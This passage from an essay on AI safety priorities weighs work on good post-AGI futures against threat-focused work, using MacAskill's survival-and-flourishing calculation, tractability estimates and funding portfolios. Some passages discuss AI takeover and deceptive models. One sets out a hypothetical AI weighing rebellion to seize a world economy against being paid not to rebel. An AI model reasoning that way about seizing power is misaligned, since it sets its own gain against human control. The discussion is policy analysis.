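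Research agendas also lean towards threats. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that alignment research mostly concerns what models should not do. The standard tests check for lies, toxic language and bias, and one covers 510 harmful behaviours. Laukkonen and colleagues want a second line of research on AI that actively helps people flourish, with users deciding what flourishing means. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside those companies. But a model that gives wise advice is only a small part of a good medium-term outcome. It wouldn't settle who controls the model or how its users earn a living.

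Some relevant work is also easy to miss because of how it is labeled. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly supports efforts to reduce existential risk, but one of its two donors, Jaan Tallinn, also wants to fund AI healthcare and "positive moralities". In 2026 the fund expected to recommend $2–4 million in a track called Freedom but recommended $31.2 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, supports work on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them. A grant to train inspectors counts as threat-focused, though many good futures would include inspectors.

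So the first claim is true if it means that few people work on good outcomes as their main subject, though some people are building things a good outcome would need.

### The missing middle

This complaint dates back to at least the late 2010s, when *Scaling Up Humanity* found "little systematic discussion" of how AI might be beneficial in the long term. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, complained more specifically that the medium term was neglected. Some people cared about existing AI and others about AI at or above the human level, but Baum knew of only two earlier studies devoted to the period in between.

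Baum called these groups presentists and futurists, and proposed the "medium-term AI hypothesis" that there is an intermediate period whose technology and social problems matter to both. Presentists favor problems that are urgent and fairly certain, while futurists favor problems with enormous consequences. Medium-term problems might have enough of each to interest both groups, or the medium term might be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists.

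Baum found some support for the hypothesis. Institutions, for example, can last from one period into the next. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it had after the Second World War, and a body set up for today's AI could one day make decisions about superintelligence. Baum reasoned about what presentists and futurists should care about but did not survey either group.

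The hypothesis is hard to apply now because Baum's medium term ends when human-level AI arrives. If Patel is right about the dates, that period is nearly over, and the years when society has to adjust will come afterwards. But earlier work on the medium term could have helped with governance. Baum warned that governance would become much harder if research towards human-level AI also made money in the short run, because companies would then have a reason to resist rules. Coefficient Giving now lists "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies" among its reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. A legislature that had prepared for this in 2020 could have written its rules before the companies had so much to lose.

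### Accounts of success that already exist

Some people in AI safety have described success in detail. In 2022, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI were about to arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. He imagined a company called Magma that is close to building such AI and has a modest lead over its rivals, then asked how Magma could make the AI safe and what the company should do with it. Nearcasting removes the need to guess what governments will look like in 2050, but its answers may go out of date if the world changes a lot before transformative AI arrives.

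The same year, Hobbhahn and colleagues sketched several routes to a good outcome in *What Success Looks Like*. In one, alignment turns out to be easy. In another, an accident leads to strict regulation, and in a third America and China cooperate.

Other writers ask for a "theory of victory", an account of how humanity could reach a state where existential risk is low and stays low. Katzke and Bullock (2024) compared three: a moratorium on advanced AI, a single well-controlled AI that stops anyone from building a dangerous one, and defensive technology that stays ahead of attackers. In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about "waystations", intermediate points worth reaching before the problem is solved, such as a global pause or AI that can do reliable safety research.

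Unlike most positive visions, these accounts give some explanation of how to get there from here. But most stop once the danger has passed. If Magma succeeds and its AI does exactly what the company wants, somebody must still decide whether Magma may use it to influence an election, and who gets the profits when it replaces most of the country's accountants.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought list problems that remain even if AI never takes over, such as a takeover by the people who control it, the rights of digital beings, and the ownership of resources in space. Leaders of AI companies mostly don't address these questions. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a consensus among these leaders that AI will "cure cancer, solve energy", which leaves open how power would be distributed.

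The neglected subject is therefore narrower than advocates of positive visions suggest. Many people study how to avoid losing control of AI, and a few philosophers study what an excellent civilisation would be like. Very few connect the two by working out, as *AI 2040* tries to, how courts, elections and wages would function in the first years after AI starts doing most expert work.

### Why so few people work on it

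Whether the neglect is a mistake depends partly on what causes it. *Mapping Positive Visions* gives one explanation that is close to Popper's point that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals. That explanation doesn't show why so few people work on conditions that most people would also want, such as being able to remove a bad government after AI has made it stronger.

Rudolf and Florence point out that the AI safety movement began on a mailing list where people discussed colonising the universe, and they think its hopes have since shrunk. They offer three more explanations. People who expect extinction concentrate on preventing it. People in policy avoid talking about anything that sounds like science fiction because they don't want to look weird. And recent progress has drawn researchers towards machine learning, where they can get results.

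The neglect would be justified only if high estimates of extinction risk are right. Fear of looking odd is no guide to a subject's importance, although it may still be sensible for an aide who needs support for an audit bill to keep quiet about asteroids. The preference for machine learning is also understandable, because a student can test a model today but not a constitution for 2040. Funders may strengthen that preference. Coefficient Giving admits that its list of 21 technical research areas is biased towards subjects its evaluators know.

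These are insiders' impressions, and nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about why they chose their subjects. The field may also be short of founders for all kinds of projects, in which case work on good outcomes may be no more neglected than work on many threats. lukeprog (2025), in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, writes that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. The examples include ordinary work such as policy advice in neglected countries. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* likewise describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns".

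But funders also influence which applications they get. According to Manifund, Project Tailwind automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone with a plan for sharing the profits of AI would probably not apply, so the foundation would never learn about the plan.

### Removing the risk or improving the future

The best-known argument that this neglect distorts priorities is a calculation. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, splits the expected value of the long-term future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the chance that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly everything of value, whether to extinction or to an AI takeover. Flourishing (F) is how good the future would be on average if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. Then

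expected value = S × F

MacAskill uses an 80% chance of survival (S) and assumes that, if we survive, the future will have 10% of the value of the best feasible one (F). Both figures are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk to survival would raise it to 10%, and so would raising F from 10% to 12.5%, because 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

Gaining two and a half percentage points means making the average surviving future a quarter better, which is harder than it may sound. With an 80% chance of survival, matching the benefit of removing all the risk always requires that same proportional improvement (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), however good the future was going to be. The next table shows how the comparison changes with other assumptions. Its last column compares completely solving the problem of flourishing with completely solving that of survival.

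| Chance of survival | Worth of the future if we survive | Worth needed to match removing all the risk | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 12.5% | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 9 |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 1 |

For someone who puts the chance of survival at 20%, removing the risk is worth as much as making the future five times better, so pessimists have some reason to concentrate on survival. But if the future would be worth only 10% of its potential even if we survive, it could be made ten times better, and flourishing is the larger problem even for them.

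That 10% is the most disputable number. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future can seem wonderful and still fall far short, because its value may be the product of many factors. If so, ten factors at 90% each give only 35% of the best possible value. One unnoticed moral catastrophe, such as the mistreatment of digital minds, could reduce the value further. Other people would call a world without war, poverty or serious disease nearly as good as it gets. For them F might be 80%, and MacAskill's argument would lose most of its force. No forecast could settle this disagreement, because it is about ethics, in particular whether a civilisation that fills a galaxy is vastly better than a happy one that stays on its home planet.

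MacAskill's two factors may also be linked. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk and value are still the original 20% and 10%. But 95% of the preventable catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, where survival is worth little, so removing all the risk would add about 0.4 percentage points of value instead of 2. The example assumes that a badly run world stays badly run, although people who have barely escaped a disaster sometimes reform their institutions.

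The calculation also concerns the very long run, so a good medium term raises F only if its effects last. Most political arrangements don't last, but MacAskill thinks AI could change this. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, lists some of his reasons: AI could enforce a treaty forever, rulers might stop dying of old age, and people could design successors who share their values. If he is wrong, a fair distribution of power in 2035 would still be good for people in 2035, but it would barely affect his comparison. MacAskill acknowledges that anyone who gives extra weight to people alive today will care more about survival than the calculation implies.

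### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

MacAskill considers tractability, or how much progress extra work would bring, the strongest objection to his view. Suppose, as an invented example, that spending a billion dollars on alignment would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19%. Spending the same amount on flourishing would do as much good if it raised the value of the future from 10% to 10.125%. Nobody could observe either change directly, but an alignment team can at least check whether a model deceives its testers, while a team working on the governance of other solar systems can check very little.

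Forethought gives several reasons for pessimism about this work. A company can pay for alignment research by itself, and a city can stockpile masks, but rights for AI systems or rules for space need legislation and often international agreement. Some people who would lose from these changes will resist them. Many of the problems also arise late, when AI could do far more work on them than people can now, so early work may prove irrelevant. And new fields take years to grow. Forethought thinks this work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away. Erdil's median forecast meets that condition, but Patel's may not.

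The main reason for optimism is that preventing an AI takeover once looked just as hopeless. A decade ago, there were almost no organisations to fund or join. Researchers then found smaller versions of the problem that they could study in existing models, and built a field around them. Forethought suggests doing the same here. Deciding which values today's models should have is a small version of deciding what superintelligence should value, and rules about mining asteroids could set a precedent for much larger claims. But AI safety is only one example, and Forethought doesn't compare it with fields that looked hopeless and never grew.

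Forethought also guesses that flourishing is a problem about 100 times larger than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The staff count, with about 33 people on other work for each person on good outcomes, fits the guess about neglect. Multiplying the three guesses makes work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable at the margin as work on survival. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark", which suggests it doesn't fully trust the multiplication either. With its lowest estimate of scale, 1.9, the same calculation gives a range of 0.19 to 19.

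These estimates are too rough to show that the field's priorities are badly wrong, but they justify paying some people to find out how tractable the work is. The field is so small that a few good results could change the answer.

### Two portfolios

A foundation might compare what it would fund if it looked only at threats with what it would fund after reading several positive visions.

| Work | Looking only at threats | After reading several visions |
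|---|---|---|
| Aligning and monitoring AI | The largest share | Still the largest share |
| Biosecurity and protecting model weights | A large share | Much the same |
| Tools for forecasting, negotiating and reasoning | Some, where they prevent a named harm | More |
| Preventing coups that use AI | Some | More |
| The character of AI models | Mostly refusing harmful requests | More, including how models advise people |
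| One central AI project or many | Whichever looks less dangerous | Depends on the vision |
| Rights for AI systems, ownership of space | Almost nothing | Depends on the vision |

Alignment and monitoring still matter because almost every vision fails without them. A country can't share out the benefits of an AI that ignores instructions, and voters can't hold officials responsible for what a deceptive model did.

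Tools for coordination and reasoning become a higher priority for a different reason. A threat-focused funder would pay for a treaty-monitoring tool but might reject one that helps a parliament understand a 900-page budget, because it wouldn't help prevent a catastrophe. But if AI starts to write most budgets, members of parliament who can't understand them will have lost much of their power.

The character of AI models becomes a higher priority because few people are responsible for it. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill says that a handful of people at each company decide how models behave towards millions of users, and that AI may eventually advise heads of state and run armies. Google DeepMind reportedly has no team dedicated to model character.

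Thinking about a good outcome can also produce ideas for preventing a bad one. In the same interview, MacAskill said rebellions are rare in rich democracies because most people there have too much to lose. He suggests training AI systems to avoid risk and then offering them income. If an AI had a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, and valued every dollar equally, it would prefer rebellion to any offer below $500 trillion. A risk-averse AI would accept far less. The idea is untested, and an AI might have no reason to believe the offer. But a researcher focused only on stopping rebellious AI might not have looked for terms that would lead it to choose not to rebel.

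Almost any positive vision of advanced AI gives a reason to stop a general from using AI to seize a country. But visions disagree about how many groups should have the most powerful AI, as Amodei's coalition and d/acc do. MacAskill prefers a project run by several democracies to one run by a single country, because one democracy might turn authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. He says that many people who worry about existential risk want power to be far more concentrated than he does. A foundation that had read only one of these visions could confidently fund the wrong project.

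However, much of the second portfolio doesn't require a positive vision. Of the actions Brobin lists under keeping options open, the first is to prevent autocracy, and the others mostly delay or limit commitments that people might regret. A funder could arrive at nearly all of them by listing more things that could go wrong, such as a coup or a treaty that nobody can repeal. Visions seem more useful for questions that wouldn't come up in any list of disasters, such as what a model should say when a lonely user asks it for advice every day.

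A simple model can help estimate how much money should move. Suppose each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of value, and a doubling for work on good outcomes adds one-twentieth as much as a doubling for threat-focused work. The best split is then 1 to 20, which gives work on good outcomes about 5% of the total, or $88 million of this year's $1.85 billion. That work already has 3% of the staff, so a sceptic who accepts this estimate could reasonably call the present balance about right. If a doubling adds one-fifth as much, the share rises to 17%, or about $310 million. The field couldn't spend that much well today because so few people work in it. Forethought itself advises many people to build up skills or savings until there is more for them to join.

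### The case for a division of labour

People in AI safety could accept all of this and still leave the work on good outcomes to others. Companies already have strong reasons to develop and sell cures, and the OpenAI Foundation has made curing diseases one of its three priorities. Far fewer people are paid to ask what could go wrong. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the safety staff of the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Moving ten of them from testing models to imagining 2040 could be a poor use of their time.

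Threat-focused groups also find it easier to keep allies. A conservative and a socialist can both support testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. If the group that proposes the tests also campaigns for a basic income, it may lose one of them and gain no support for the tests.

Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that preventing harms and promoting good behaviour are such separate kinds of work. They think that training models towards good behaviour could prevent some harms that researchers now fix one at a time, such as flattering users. They compare this with psychology, where methods for increasing wellbeing have also reduced psychiatric symptoms. If the same is true of AI, that would be an excellent reason to combine the two kinds of work, but this needs to be tested by experiment. A laboratory could train one model on a list of forbidden behaviours and another on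 examples of good advice, then test both for flattery.

A division of labour also works only if somebody does the other half. People are working on cures, but it is less clear that anyone is working on limits on power, because a company seldom profits from rules that stop it becoming too powerful, and Forethought notes that although many people work against autocracy, very few study coups that use AI. Forethought also expected that the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), would not want to fund many of the areas Forethought recommends.

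The need is also more urgent for some questions than for others. Companies are choosing the character of their models now, and millions of people already take advice from those models. Most rules about ownership in space can probably wait until people know more, unless a government is about to make the first claims permanent.
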